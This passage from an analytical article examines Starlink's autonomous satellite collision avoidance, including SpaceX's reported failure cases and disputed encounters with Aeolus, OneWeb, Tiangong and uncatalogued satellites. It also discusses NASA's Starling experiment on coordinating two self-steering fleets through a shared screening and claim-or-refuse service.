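| Newly launched satellites without adequate screening or predicted paths | 5 |
| Outage of space-track.org | 3 |
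| Maneuvering satellites with an inaccurate or missing ephemeris | 2 |

Five of the 12 tracking cases involved RBSP A, a retired NASA science satellite with long booms and a very elongated orbit. In its own assessment, SpaceX attributes none of the 22 cases to a fault in its satellites or software. It does not give the collision probabilities, so some of these encounters may have been only slightly above its very low threshold.

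The record has improved. Space Intel Report's account of the filing for June to November 2024 lists 100 such cases, although the fleet made only a quarter as many maneuvers then. The warning came too late in 93 cases, 25 of them during severe geomagnetic storms, when air drag changed quickly. Degraded hardware caused the other seven. Calmer space weather may explain part of the improvement.

Human approval would have prevented few of the recent failures. A person could not have acted on a warning that had not arrived, and would have had the same inconsistent radar data. People could have helped most with the two maneuvering satellites, if they could reach the operators. SpaceX says many operators do not list contact details, and it takes responsibility for moving its own satellites when nobody answers.

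### NASA holds its course while Starlink moves

Starlink's short planning times are a problem for other operators whose satellites can maneuver. A Starlink satellite at its working altitude typically fires its thrusters within five hours of finalizing a plan, while the military screens for close approaches every eight hours. So another operator may not learn of the burn until it is over, and may be planning a maneuver of its own.

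SpaceX publishes each satellite's predicted path for the next 72 hours and updates it three times a day. These forecasts help, but the onboard software can still change the path after publication. Pultarova's 2024 article cites a study by the tracking company COMSPOC, which found that a satellite could be up to 40 kilometers from its forecast position after a maneuver.

Under the *Nonreimbursable Space Act Agreement* that NASA and SpaceX signed in January 2021, Starlink satellites take evasive action and NASA spacecraft keep to their planned paths unless SpaceX tells NASA otherwise. The military screens the two fleets against each other at least three times a day, and SpaceX uploads the results to its satellites. SpaceX has also agreed to keep its satellites out of a zone around the space station that extends 2 kilometers above and below it and 25 kilometers in the other directions.

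According to Hejduk and colleagues, NASA has to share its planned maneuvers at least 24 hours ahead and then stick to them. Otherwise a Starlink satellite might avoid a path that the NASA spacecraft no longer follows. Even canceling a burn can cause this problem. In the earlier example, the survey satellite's team called off a burn on Thursday evening, hours before it was due. If a Starlink satellite had planned its path around that burn, the team would have needed to alert SpaceX quickly.

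Under the agreement, a NASA mission that needs an unscreened maneuver within 24 hours contacts SpaceX and supplies new conjunction data. In an emergency, NASA tries to give at least eight hours' notice. That could be difficult for the space station, whose controllers agreed to its October 2014 emergency maneuver only about six hours before a fragment was due to pass. Both sides have promised only "reasonable efforts," so a shorter warning would not necessarily break the agreement.

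NASA may sometimes have to move its spacecraft instead, and the agreement mentions launch problems and faults in a Starlink satellite's navigation or propulsion as possible reasons. Newly released satellites also pose a risk, because their automatic collision avoidance is not yet fully available and the military has not cataloged them. NASA therefore checks SpaceX's planned launches and can ask the company to avoid certain times.

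The arrangement saves NASA's teams a good deal of work, since they do not have to negotiate every close approach or use fuel to avoid it, but they give up some freedom to change their plans at short notice. Hejduk and colleagues acknowledge the one-sided burden on SpaceX and the restrictions on NASA, but consider the approach effective. The agreement describes a goal of about 1,500 Starlink satellites by 2021. More than 10,000 are now in orbit, so NASA's missions are likely to encounter them far more often, and the promise not to maneuver restricts those missions more. The approach also depends on one party being able to go a day without maneuvering, so two fleets that both maneuver autonomously would need another solution.

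### Dividing responsibility by time

When a satellite passes through Starlink's altitudes on its way to or from another orbit, SpaceX and the other operator typically divide responsibility for avoiding a collision according to the time left before closest approach. SpaceX calls this "time-domain deconfliction." It adapts industry guidance, which normally makes the passing satellite's operator responsible. *Orbital Safety Best Practices for Satellite Operators* (2026), published by the American aerospace society AIAA and signed by SpaceX, Amazon Leo, Eutelsat and Iridium, repeats this principle.

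Suppose the survey satellite is climbing through Starlink's altitude and its operator has agreed with SpaceX on a handover 24 hours before closest approach. Until noon on Thursday, the operator is responsible for reducing the risk of Friday's encounter. If the operator moves its satellite far enough, the Starlink satellite doesn't need to move. If the burn falls short or a fault prevents it, the Starlink satellite still has a day to maneuver.

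Either operator can therefore make up for a failure by the other, and their teams do not have to discuss every encounter. But the passing satellite must stay on its published path after the handover, because a late correction could send it toward where the Starlink satellite is going.

The division also favors the operator that can wait. Hejduk and colleagues point out that if one operator has to commit to a maneuver 24 hours ahead and the other only 12, the second could always leave the work to the first. Time-domain deconfliction formalizes this order, and Starlink usually benefits because its planning times are short. That seems fair when the other satellite is only passing through and would normally have to give way, but it would be harder to justify between two satellites that both operate at the same altitude.

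An operator that knows Starlink will act in the end could also be tempted to save fuel by doing nothing before the handover. This would be hard to detect from public records, because SpaceX says it cannot accurately count how often other satellites maneuver under these agreements. Its figure of fewer than 20 maneuvers by others excludes those made under the agreements, so it probably understates how often other operators move for Starlink.

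## Four encounters between Starlink and spacecraft steered by others

An agreement on who moves works only if the two operators can reach each other and each has a reliable forecast of the other satellite's path. In the encounters below, operators lacked contact or a reliable forecast, or did not trust what they had. The first three became public because another operator or government complained, and the fourth because SpaceX described it when introducing a new service. These are four cases among hundreds of thousands of maneuvers, so they cannot show how often coordination fails. All times are in UTC.

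### Aeolus: an answer that went out of date

In late August 2019, US military data showed that ESA's satellite Aeolus would pass close to Starlink-44 at 11:02 on Monday, September 2. SpaceX had launched Starlink-44 in May as one of the fleet's first 60 satellites.

According to ESA (2019), its team contacted SpaceX on Wednesday, August 28, and SpaceX replied within a day that it did not plan to act. On Thursday evening, the collision probability passed ESA's maneuver threshold of 1 in 10,000 for the first time. The team prepared a maneuver to raise Aeolus by 350 meters and kept monitoring the risk. On Sunday, with the probability at about 1 in 1,000, the team decided to carry out the maneuver and sent the commands. Aeolus fired its thrusters three times between 10:14 and 10:18 on Monday, about 45 minutes before the predicted encounter, and made contact as expected half an hour after the encounter.

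In a statement printed in full in SpacePolicyOnline's *ESA Urges Automated Satellite Collision Avoidance Systems After Aeolus/Starlink Maneuver*, SpaceX explains why it stopped replying after Wednesday. When SpaceX and ESA last exchanged emails, the collision probability was about 1 in 50,000, and both thought a maneuver unnecessary. The probability later rose to 1.69 in 1,000, but a bug in SpaceX's paging system kept the on-call operator from seeing ESA's further messages.

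The two accounts are more compatible than they seemed in some press reports at the time, which made SpaceX's answer sound like a refusal to move. That answer was reasonable on Wednesday, when the risk was about a fifth of ESA's threshold, but nobody at SpaceX revised it when the risk grew. ESA told Gizmodo that it had shared its maneuver plans with SpaceX in the meantime. ESA's Holger Krag said that no one was at fault, but in 2021 Rolf Densing, the agency's director of operations, called the encounter a close call in which coordination "did not work very well." He added that SpaceX had been very cooperative since.

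Starlink's automated avoidance system played no part in the encounter. According to SpaceNews, David Goldstein of SpaceX told a conference later that September that the company was bringing Starlink-44 down as a test and that the system was not active on it. The encounter fell on a three-day holiday weekend. By then, the working Starlink satellites had made 21 autonomous maneuvers, all to avoid objects that could not maneuver themselves, and people still double-checked the software's analyses. A Telegraph article reprinted by the NZ Herald in 2021 states that SpaceX shut the system off after the satellite came close to Aeolus, which contradicts Goldstein's account.

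The part that failed in the 2019 Aeolus encounter was the pager that should have brought a person into the decision, but the encounter has become a standard example in debates about automation. At an April 2022 meeting that SpaceX attended, government and industry experts cited it as evidence that automated avoidance is sensitive to procedural glitches. The meeting's summary, the Maui Economic Development Board and the Aerospace Corporation's *Autonomous Collision Avoidance Systems* (2022), also concludes that inconsistent conjunction data messages still require human judgment.

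SpaceX's early answer did let ESA plan its maneuver on the assumption that Starlink-44 would stay on its course. If the automated system had been active, the Starlink satellite might have moved as well, and ESA would have had to find out where it was going. OneWeb, a rival internet satellite company, faced this problem two years later.

### OneWeb: switched off by request

On March 25, 2021, a Russian rocket launched 36 OneWeb satellites. One of them, OneWeb-0178, was climbing toward its working orbit when the military warned of a conjunction with Starlink-1546 about 450 kilometers up. The first entry in the table is OneWeb's version, as SpaceNews reported it that April. The other entries come from a chronology that Goldman, SpaceX's director of satellite policy, filed with the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) (Goldman, 2021).

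| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| March 30 | The military estimates a miss of about 60 meters on April 3 and a collision probability of 1.3 percent |
| April 1, 18:26 | OneWeb emails SpaceX, which answers within minutes that Starlink-1546 can maneuver |
| April 2, 12:20 | OneWeb asks for details. SpaceX explains that its satellites maneuver above 1 in 100,000, about 12 hours before closest approach |
| April 2, 17:30 | In a first call, SpaceX offers to move its satellite by manual command. Both sides agree to wait for the next military message |
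| April 2, 19:15 | In a second call, OneWeb decides to move its own satellite and asks SpaceX to turn off automated avoidance on Starlink-1546. SpaceX does so |
| April 2, 22:50 | OneWeb sends SpaceX its maneuver plan, which the military has screened |
| Before the burn | A new military message puts the collision probability below the usual thresholds |
| April 3, 11:27 | OneWeb-0178 maneuvers |

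Both companies agree that SpaceX switched the system off, but they disagree about why. Chris McLaughlin, OneWeb's head of government affairs, first told The Verge that SpaceX had disabled it so that OneWeb could maneuver safely. He later told The Wall Street Journal that SpaceX had said it could do nothing to avoid a collision, so it switched the system off. SpaceX replied that OneWeb had asked it to switch the system off, and that Starlink-1546 was able to move the whole time.

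SpaceX's version is more convincing. It matches both McLaughlin's first statement and his remark to the Telegraph that OneWeb's engineers were not prepared to let Starlink "go fully automated" because they "had no idea how it worked." In its own FCC filing, OneWeb stood by its story and denied offering to retract anything, but the parts that SpaceNews quotes do not dispute the request. The companies also differ on how quickly SpaceX answered. McLaughlin said SpaceX took some time to answer OneWeb's first emails, and then told OneWeb not to worry.

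The request made sense because OneWeb's engineers could not inspect the rules Starlink-1546 would have followed, and the satellite might have moved after they had committed to a path. Turning the system off made the satellite predictable but also removed a safeguard. If OneWeb's burn had failed, the satellite would not have responded on its own, and SpaceX would have had to switch the system back on or send a command by hand.

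### Was the OneWeb encounter dangerous?

The 1.3 percent figure is probably much too high. It came from comparing the two companies' ephemerides. According to SpaceX, OneWeb acknowledged on the first call that its covariances were too small, which was a known problem. If the predicted miss is small compared with the uncertainty, the approximate formula in the first section reduces to R²/(2σxσy), so tripling both uncertainties cuts the collision probability to a ninth.

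This explanation may be incomplete. SpaceX says the valid messages gave collision probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000. Both uncertainties would have to be at least eleven times larger for the covariance alone to bring 1.3 percent down to 1 in 10,000. More likely, the valid messages also predicted a different miss distance.

SpaceX's own range of collision probabilities is less reassuring than its description of the event. The range lies at or above 1 in 100,000, the threshold at which Starlink satellites then maneuvered, so Starlink-1546 would have moved by itself if the risk had stayed there. The satellites finally missed each other by 1,120 meters according to the military, or 1,072 meters according to the tracking company LeoLabs, and the final collision probability was less than 1 in 100 billion billion. These figures are little evidence of the earlier risk, because OneWeb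 had moved its satellite by then.

The best evidence that this was not a near miss is a message that arrived after OneWeb had planned its maneuver but before the burn. It gave a collision probability below any threshold for maneuvering, and the probability kept falling in later messages. So there was probably no real danger by the morning of April 3. But OneWeb had to decide on the evening of April 2, before that message arrived, because its team needed more time than SpaceX's to plan a maneuver. OneWeb could perhaps have canceled the burn when the message came, as NASA's teams routinely do.

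Both companies had an interest in how the encounter was described, because SpaceX was asking the FCC for permission to lower 2,825 planned satellites to about 550 kilometers and OneWeb opposed the request. On April 14, OneWeb proposed to an FCC commissioner that SpaceX be required to coordinate closely with other operators and "not rely solely on its automated system." But a week later, OneWeb praised the exchange between the two engineering teams as outstanding, and McLaughlin said SpaceX had offered to explain its algorithm. The two companies had also handled a conjunction without trouble in March 2020. After their teams talked, Starlink-1057 made an autonomous maneuver and the OneWeb satellite stayed on its path.

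### Tiangong: two notes to the United Nations

China complained about Starlink more formally, in a diplomatic note to the UN secretary-general. *Note verbale dated 3 December 2021 from the Permanent Mission of China* (2021) reported that China's crewed Tiangong space station had moved twice that year to avoid Starlink satellites.

In the first case, according to China, Starlink-1095 left its orbit at about 555 kilometers in May, descended to about 382 kilometers by June 24, and stayed there, just below China's space station at about 390 kilometers. The station maneuvered on the evening of July 1. In the second case, on October 21, Starlink-2305 was maneuvering continuously. China wrote that it moved the station again because it did not know the maneuver strategy and could hardly assess the errors in the satellite's predicted orbit.

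Jonathan McDowell, an astrophysicist who monitors space activity, reconstructed both events from public orbit data. The Space Review's *The Starlink-China Space Station near-collision* (2022) reproduces his results. On July 1, the station adjusted its orbit at 09:50 UTC, about three and a half hours before Starlink-1095 was due to pass within a kilometer. The satellite seems to have made a small avoidance burn around the same time as the station's maneuver. In October, the station moved at 03:16 UTC, almost 19 hours before Starlink-2305 was due to pass within a kilometer while climbing to its working orbit. McDowell found no sign that the satellite moved to avoid the station.

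The United States does not dispute that the station maneuvered. In its reply, *Note verbale datée du 28 janvier 2022, adressée au Secrétaire général* (2022), the Permanent Mission of the United States to the United Nations states that US Space Command did not estimate a significant collision probability in either case. Neither event met the criteria for an emergency notice, so the military sent none. The US had not heard of any attempt by China to contact the military or SpaceX before the December note.

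At a press conference in February 2022, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Zhao Lijian said that China had emailed the American side several times after the incidents and received no answer, SpaceNews reported. These statements contradict each other unless the emails were lost or misdirected. SpaceX also had trouble communicating with China. Bill Gerstenmaier, a vice president at the company, had said in November 2021 that it did not know exactly whom to contact there. It passed its information to the State Department, and he did not know what happened to it after that.

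The two governments disagreed about the danger, but they could both be right by their own standards. Neither published a collision probability or a predicted miss distance. According to Goldman's filing on the OneWeb encounter, the military then alerted satellite operators when the closest approach was within 72 hours, the predicted miss distance was less than 1 kilometer and the collision probability was above 1 in 10,000. If the same rule applied to Tiangong, a pass at a few hundred meters with a probability of 5 in 100,000 would not have triggered an alert. NASA's flight controllers would normally move the International Space Station for the same risk, because the station's threshold is lower.

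Zhao Lijian similarly said that the US was in no position to set emergency thresholds by itself, as Zhao Jia (2022) reported in *China hits back at US after satellite near-misses*.

McDowell's distances are uncertain too, because public orbit data can be wrong by kilometers, particularly for a satellite under constant thrust. The data are good evidence that the passes and maneuvers took place, but not of exactly how close the spacecraft would have come.

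The July encounter may have been the more worrying of the two, whatever the probability of a collision was. If McDowell is right, both spacecraft changed course within a few hours of the pass and neither operator had told the other. Two such maneuvers can cancel each other out. The lack of a Starlink burn in October doesn't necessarily mean the automated system failed, because Starlink satellites at the time usually maneuvered about 12 hours before closest approach, and the station had moved well before that.

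The tracking company COMSPOC calculated that Starlink satellites accounted for about 7 percent of all close approaches to Tiangong. Most of the approaches involved debris, including fragments from China's own antisatellite test in 2007. In February 2022, China began publishing the station's orbit every day, which gave other operators an official source for it.

### Late 2025: a miss of nine kilometers becomes 60 meters

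The most recent of the four encounters is the only one in which Starlink's automation is said to have averted the danger. The account comes from *Stargaze*, a SpaceX web page introducing the company's tracking service. In late 2025, a Starlink satellite was due to pass about 9,000 meters from another operator's satellite, which could maneuver but whose operator did not share an ephemeris. Five hours before closest approach, the other satellite fired its thrusters, and the expected miss distance shrank to about 60 meters. The tracking service detected the change, and within an hour of the detection the Starlink satellite had planned an avoidance maneuver.

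SpaceX does not name the other satellite, its operator or the date, so outsiders cannot check the account against their own tracking data. It also gives no collision probability and does not say how long the detection took, only that it happened "quickly."

In the pictures from Starlink's star-tracking cameras, anything that is not a star could be a satellite or a piece of debris. One sighting gives a direction but not a distance, so software has to combine sightings from different places and times to work out an orbit. It then predicts where the object will go, screens the prediction against the paths of participating satellites and produces conjunction data messages within minutes.

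The system's strength is its number of cameras. SpaceX reports nearly 30,000 of them and about 30 million sightings a day, an average of one sighting per camera about every 86 seconds. Ground radars may observe an object only a few times a day. If the object maneuvers between two observations, its predicted path is wrong until a sensor observes it again.

Even frequent observations do not reveal a maneuver at once. If the other satellite's shift was mostly along its own path, the formula in the section on NASA gives a burn of about 17 centimeters per second. Ten minutes later, the satellite would have been only about 100 meters from its predicted position, which could easily look like an ordinary prediction error. After an hour, the difference would have been more than 2 kilometers. Detection software needs a threshold for how large a deviation counts as a maneuver, and a lower threshold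 causes more false alarms.

The cameras also have limited reach. In Breaking Defense's *SpaceX unveils ‘Stargaze’ space tracking system* (2026), a government expert said the data would be relevant only to satellites in the lower part of low orbit, because "star trackers aren't telescopes." Richard DalBello, former head of the Office of Space Commerce, welcomed the service but argued that governments still need a neutral one that does not depend on a single operator's interests. SpaceX opened Stargaze to outside operators on August 25, 2026, according to SatNews' *SpaceX Expands ‘Stargaze’ Free Space Safety Service for Commercial Satellite Operators* (2026). More than a dozen operators had already tested the underlying platform.

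Unannounced maneuvers seem to be common. SpaceX recorded about 164,000 close approaches in six months within four hours of another satellite's unannounced maneuver, according to WFTV's *SpaceX urges satellite operators to share flight paths to avoid collisions* (2026). That is about 900 a day. We can't tell how many resembled the encounter of late 2025 without knowing how close they were. Starlink encountered about 650 other maneuvering satellites in 2026, and only about half of their operators shared flight paths. In its FCC report of July 2026, SpaceX adds that some operators publish an ephemeris only before certain maneuvers, or too late for screening, and that others publish physically impossible paths. Goldman's *SpaceX Gen 1 and Gen 2 Semi-Annual Reports* (2026) singles out Chinese and Russian operators for often sharing neither ephemerides nor contact details.

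### Where the five hours went

SpaceX argues that the response might have failed if observations had been less frequent, screening had taken longer, or the reaction had required human approval. These delays differ greatly in length.

| Step | Starlink, late 2025 | Usual process on the ground |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the maneuver | No time published | Wait for the next radar observations, possibly hours |
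| Screen the new path | Minutes | Up to 16 hours with the military's eight-hour cycle |
| Approve a response | No separate step | Minutes to hours, depending on who is on duty |
| Send data or commands to the satellite | Less than an hour, including planning | Wait for the next contact with the satellite |

Screening ran every eight hours, so there was a three-in-eight chance that no run would start in the five hours between the maneuver and the encounter. A run that did start would have helped only if radars had already observed the satellite on its new path. A faster screening service such as TraCSS would still have needed those observations, because the operator that knew about the maneuver was not sharing that information.

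Approval is a smaller obstacle. Let D be the hours needed to detect the maneuver and A the hours needed for a person to approve the response. SpaceX's other steps took at most one hour, so the time left for the avoidance maneuver to take effect was at least

5 − 1 − D − A = 4 − D − A hours.

Suppose detection took half an hour. If no approval is needed, three and a half hours remain. If an engineer on call needs 15 minutes to review and approve the plan, three and a quarter hours remain, and the satellite needs a burn about 8 percent stronger to shift the same distance along its path. If approval takes two hours, as a difficult case might at ESA, an hour and a half remains and the burn has to be more than twice as strong, which may be hard for a satellite with weak electric thrusters. If nobody answers the pager, as with Aeolus, the satellite stays on course.

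A Starlink satellite already needed new conjunction data from the ground before it could plan a response. Sending the plan down for human approval and receiving an answer would have added very little time, because its links are almost always available. For a satellite that reaches a ground station only every few hours, the same exchange could take longer than the decision itself. The designers of mOCAS rejected human checks for this reason, which does not apply to Starlink.

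The earlier encounters show that people can approve burns late if they have prepared. Aeolus fired its thrusters about 45 minutes before closest approach, but ESA had been following the conjunction for about a week. In July 2021, Tiangong moved about three and a half hours before its closest approach. OneWeb took more than three and a half hours to get from its decision to a screened plan, and its satellite fired its thrusters more than 16 hours after the decision. A team working at that pace could not have responded in time to a maneuver made five hours before the encounter, even if its manager had approved the response instantly.

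SpaceX's claim is therefore right about a slow approval process but unconvincing about a fast one. The response was possible mainly because Stargaze detected the maneuver and screened the new path quickly. An operator with the same data, constant contact with its satellite and someone on duty at the console could probably have approved this one maneuver in time.

### New satellites that nobody has cataloged

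Fast decisions help less when the other satellite has just reached orbit. On December 12, 2025, one of nine satellites from a Chinese launch a few days earlier passed about 200 meters from Starlink-6079 at an altitude of 560 kilometers. Space.com's *Spacecraft from Chinese launch nearly slammed into Starlink satellite, SpaceX says* reports that Michael Nicolls, SpaceX's vice president of Starlink engineering, said nobody had coordinated the launch with operators of existing satellites, as far as the company knew. US tracking data did not arrive in time for an avoidance maneuver. This appears to be a different event from the one in SpaceX's Stargaze account, in which the Starlink satellite responded.

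Screening has a known gap after launch. Launch screening ends soon after liftoff, but the military may need from a day to several weeks to catalog the new satellites and screen them for conjunctions. SpaceX releases its own satellites at about 300 kilometers, where there is little traffic, and arranges temporary catalog numbers for them in advance.

A similar dispute followed an Ariane launch of satellites for Amazon Leo, Amazon's internet fleet, on February 12, 2026. SpaceX told the FCC that Amazon had not screened the launch effectively and that Starlink satellites had to make 30 avoidance maneuvers within hours, according to Broadband Breakfast's *SpaceX, Amazon Clash on Satellite Collision Risks*. In its reply to the FCC, Amazon Leo (2026) did not contest the number but argued that SpaceX had created the overlap by lowering Starlink satellites to between 475 and 485 kilometers, into the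 range where rockets release Amazon's satellites. SpaceX had launched Amazon satellites to 460 kilometers in 2025 without objecting.

Amazon also uses a higher collision probability threshold, 1 in 100,000, which is about 33 times Starlink's. Some of the 30 maneuvers may therefore have been for conjunctions that Amazon would have considered safe. SpaceX has not published the collision probabilities.

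Amazon committed to a lower release altitude from its fourth Ariane mission onward. It wrote that changing sooner would delay launches by months, because Arianespace, which operates the rocket, needs three to six months to recalculate a mission for a new target orbit.

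## Starling and Starlink: coordinating two fleets that both steer themselves

NASA avoids conflicts between its spacecraft and Starlink by announcing maneuvers a day ahead and then keeping to the published path. A second fleet that steers itself could not do this without losing its main advantage, the ability to change plans within hours. Hejduk and colleagues concluded in 2023 that operators had no workable way to coordinate two such fleets flying close together. NASA's Starling mission gave operators a reason to develop one, because its four small satellites also plan their own maneuvers and were going to fly near Starlink.

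### How two safe plans can lead to a collision

Suppose satellite A will pass 200 meters above satellite B. A's software plans a routine correction that will lower A by 300 meters before the encounter. It checks the plan against B's published path and finds that A would pass 100 meters below B, which A's operator considers safe. B's operator is more cautious and requires more than 200 meters of separation, so B's software plans to lower B by 100 meters.

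| Who maneuvers | Result |
|---|---|
| Neither | A passes 200 m above B |
| Only A | A passes 100 m below B |
| Only B | A passes 300 m above B |
| Both | A and B are at the same height |

Each plan works only if the other satellite stays on its old path. Even if the operators share their plans, they may discover the conflict too late. A Starlink satellite can fire its thrusters before the military's next screening. If the second fleet responds as quickly, both satellites may have maneuvered before either operator receives a warning based on the new paths.

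A second round of maneuvers may not solve the problem. If both programs detect the danger and each raises its satellite by 200 meters, A and B are at the same height again. Real satellites would rarely match each other this exactly, but Luna and colleagues warn that autonomous systems acting without coordination could set off chains of counter-maneuvers. Each extra burn uses fuel and makes the published paths less reliable.

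Borowitz, Gunter and colleagues point out in *Exploring the Effectiveness of Maneuvering Guidelines for Space Traffic Management* that there is no broadly agreed rule about which satellite should move. Such a rule would help, but it would not be enough on its own. If B always had to avoid A, A's routine correction could still spoil B's avoidance maneuver, so A would also have to announce its correction in time or stay on its old path until the encounter was over.

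Hejduk and colleagues compare this danger to the 2009 collision between Iridium 33 and Cosmos 2251. The comparison is misleading, because only Iridium 33 could maneuver.

### Four small satellites near Starlink

Each Starling satellite is about the size of two stacked cereal boxes, according to NASA's *What is Starling*. The mission was originally designed to test how a group of spacecraft could navigate, communicate and plan maneuvers with little help from the ground. The satellites shared a rocket with other payloads, and the launch company first planned to release them at 550 kilometers, in the middle of the Starlink fleet. After negotiations, they went into orbit at about 575 kilometers in July 2023 (Cannon (2023), in *Starling Swarm Technology Mission Status and Extended Mission*).

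They still had conjunctions with Starlink satellites there, but most were not dangerous enough to require a maneuver. This suited an experiment because the team could practice on real encounters with little risk.

NASA's Ames Research Center had been working on the coordination problem with SpaceX and others since the summer of 2021. Emergent Space Technologies supplied Starling's steering software and extended it to use uploaded conjunction data messages, as Starlink does. The software could then calculate collision probabilities onboard and plan avoidance maneuvers. Under the design, a satellite would fly its maneuver only after a shared service on the ground had cleared the new path. Because software would give this clearance, the maneuver would still be autonomous.

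### Screening in less than a minute

The shared service stores the latest ephemeris of every participating satellite. When an operator submits a new one, software compares it with all the others and sends conjunction data messages to the operators concerned. The designers aimed to do this in less than a minute. TraCSS takes a few minutes but lets operators of large constellations submit thousands of ephemerides at once, according to the Office of Space Commerce's *TraCSS Update*.

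Fast screening matters most for satellites without constant contact with the ground. Newman and Hejduk explain that such a satellite should be able to get a plan screened during a single pass over a ground station, which in low orbit typically lasts around ten minutes. In that time, the satellite has to send down its plan, its operator has to turn the plan into an ephemeris and submit it, and the results have to go back up. If screening takes too long, the satellite must wait for its next contact, which could be hours later.

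The calculation is manageable. Software first discards pairs of orbits that cannot meet, such as circular orbits at 500 and 700 kilometers, and then compares the remaining paths in detail. Many computers can share this work.

The fast screening covers participating satellites. The designers left open whether the database would also contain debris. A path that passes this screening could still lead toward a piece of debris, and the satellite needs other data to avoid it.

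Operators can submit an ephemeris in three ways.

| Submission | Meaning | What the service does |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate | The operator is exploring this path | Sends the results only to that operator |
| Candidate-definitive | The operator will follow this path if it is safe enough | Adopts the path if every conjunction is within the operator's risk limit, and otherwise keeps the old one |
| Definitive | The operator intends to follow this path in any case | Adopts the path and warns both operators of any dangerous conjunction |

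Suppose A's operator submits its 300-meter drop as candidate-definitive at noon, and the service adopts it within a minute. Five minutes later, B's operator submits two options in order of preference: dropping 100 meters or rising 200 meters. The service rejects the first because it would put B at A's new height. It accepts the second, which puts B 300 meters above A, so the conflict is resolved before either satellite fires its thrusters.

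### Why the designers rejected first come, first served

For some time, the designers thought that all operators should use the candidate-definitive option. The database would then contain only paths without dangerous conjunctions, and the operator who submitted first would have priority. This rule has serious flaws, although it is easy to understand and treats everyone alike.

The database could not stay free of conflicts. A satellite without thrusters follows the same orbit whether or not the service accepts its ephemeris, so the service has to accept it even if the orbit leads toward another satellite. Space weather can also change air drag, so a routine update without any maneuver may reveal a new conflict. Whichever operator submitted that update then has to move its satellite.

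This penalizes operators who update often. Suppose a change in air drag creates a conflict at a random time, and the next update from either operator will reveal it. One operator updates every hour, as SpaceX now does for Starlink, and the other once a day. The hourly operator's next update is half an hour away on average, so the chance that the daily operator's update comes first is

0.5/24 ≈ 2 percent.

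The operator that updates hourly would have to maneuver in about 98 percent of these cases, even though it provides fresher data. This would give other operators a reason to update less often. The service could require everyone to update at the same intervals, but tiny differences in timing would then determine who moves.

The order of submission is also a poor guide to which satellite should move, because that depends on the geometry of the encounter and on the operators' priorities, such as saving fuel or continuing an observation.

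A central authority could weigh these factors and assign each conjunction to one operator. But it would need detailed and possibly confidential information about every satellite, and all operators would have to accept its rules. Newman and Hejduk consider such agreement highly unlikely, since the European Union, Australia, Japan and India are all building their own centers and probably want their own rules. They think agreement with Russia and China is even less likely. ESA's CREAM would let operators' programs negotiate instead, but these programs would also need to compare information such as fuel use and remaining lifetime.

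Having a central authority assign which satellite moves would also make private agreements between operators difficult. Operators of large constellations adapt even the widely accepted principle that a passing satellite should give way to suit their needs. Two operators might agree on special rules for a group of satellites climbing through one operator's fleet, and change those rules from day to day. The authority would have to reprogram its system each time.

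Assigning a maneuver does not guarantee it will happen either. The authority could not force an operator to obey, and a ground station failure could keep an order from arriving. The other operator might then wrongly assume that somebody was dealing with the danger.

### Claiming or refusing responsibility

The designers instead chose a shared list of dangerous conjunctions, where operators can volunteer to take responsibility for each one. The list includes every conjunction above either operator's maneuver threshold. Each entry starts with the status "none," meaning neither operator has taken a position on it.

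An operator who changes the status to "claimed" promises to soon submit a new ephemeris that avoids the encounter without creating another dangerous one. The other operator should then keep its satellite on its current path until the encounter is over. If it maneuvers anyway, it may have to maneuver again. Once the new ephemeris passes screening, the service marks the conjunction as resolved, but flags it again if the risk rises.

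"Refused" means that an operator will not move its satellite, so the other operator knows it has to act. The satellite may have no thrusters, or a fault may have disabled them. The conjunction may have appeared too late to plan a maneuver, or its collision probability may be below the operator's threshold. Some operators may share ephemerides but never agree to maneuver.

In the example, A's operator could claim the conjunction before A's planned drop, and B's software would then cancel B's maneuver. If A's thrusters failed before the burn, its operator could change the status to "refused" and B could move instead.

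A shared status list is a clear improvement on email. SpaceX's early answer to ESA about Aeolus went out of date as the risk grew. A listed status is easier to update and visible to both operators, though a person or software still has to update it when circumstances change.

The scheme largely leaves open how to divide maneuvers fairly. An operator who can decide late can still leave the maneuver to one who must commit earlier. Hejduk and colleagues think no system can avoid this, and they leave guidance to licensing authorities. The planned public record of claims and refusals would help those authorities see whether an operator regularly left maneuvers to others.

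Under this scheme, differences in threshold also leave the most cautious operator with the most work. An operator with a threshold of 1 in 10,000 could in good faith decline to maneuver for a conjunction with a collision probability of 1 in 100,000. That probability is about 33 times Starlink's threshold, so SpaceX would normally end up moving its satellite.

Two equally fast fleets could also wait for each other until neither has enough time left to maneuver. The status "none" shows that the other operator has not acted, but not whether it will. The designers accept that all operators would need to follow a few basic rules, such as not leaving a collision probability above 1 in 10,000 unresolved. This rule requires a maneuver but does not determine which operator performs it. A default could assign the maneuver, for example to the satellite with the lower catalog number if nobody had claimed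 the conjunction by a fixed time. The default would be arbitrary, but operators could agree to override it.

### What the experiment was supposed to test

The experiment was originally due to run from January to September 2024. The team planned to lower the threshold for action so that the system would treat fairly harmless encounters as dangerous. People would monitor the process and could stop it with kill switches. If a conjunction's collision probability exceeded the usual thresholds, between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000, people would handle it outside the experiment. If there were too few encounters, controllers could carefully lower Starling into the Starlink fleet.

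These precautions were sensible, but they meant the experiment would provide little direct evidence of how the system performs when a collision is a serious possibility.

Newman and Hejduk list three main targets: the service should return results in less than a minute, and the onboard software should identify nearly all serious conjunctions and plan maneuvers for nearly all of them. The team could tolerate an occasional miss because conjunctions typically appear seven days ahead, which gives the software several chances to catch each one. If each check independently caught 90 percent of serious conjunctions, three checks would miss only 1 in 1,000. But a wrong ephemeris or a programming mistake could make the software miss the same conjunction every time.

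One of the four satellites had problems that required frequent reboots and delayed the experiment by about five months. The new schedule began on May 20, 2024, and ran to the end of the year. The team planned to spend the first couple of months checking that all the software was in place and testing parts of the system separately.

### One reported success

By March 2025, SpaceX had built the screening service it designed with NASA. That month, NASA reported that Starling had used the service to accept responsibility for a close approach with a Starlink satellite, then autonomously planned and executed a maneuver that resolved it. SpaceX usually takes responsibility for moving when another operator shares its predicted path, according to project manager Nathan Benz, but Starling took it in this test.

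Starling's maneuver was real, but the satellites were probably never at much risk of colliding. NASA's *What is Starling*, revised in March 2026, describes the event as a "conjunction simulation test with a Starlink satellite," which fits the plan to treat harmless encounters as dangerous.

The number of such maneuvers is also unclear. NASA's accounts describe one, whereas SpaceNews' *Making multiple breakthroughs in spacecraft swarms* refers to "maneuvers." Neither NASA nor SpaceNews gives the number of trials, the screening times or the number of failures. The program of the 2025 Small Satellite Conference lists an August 11 technical talk on the experiment by members of the team.

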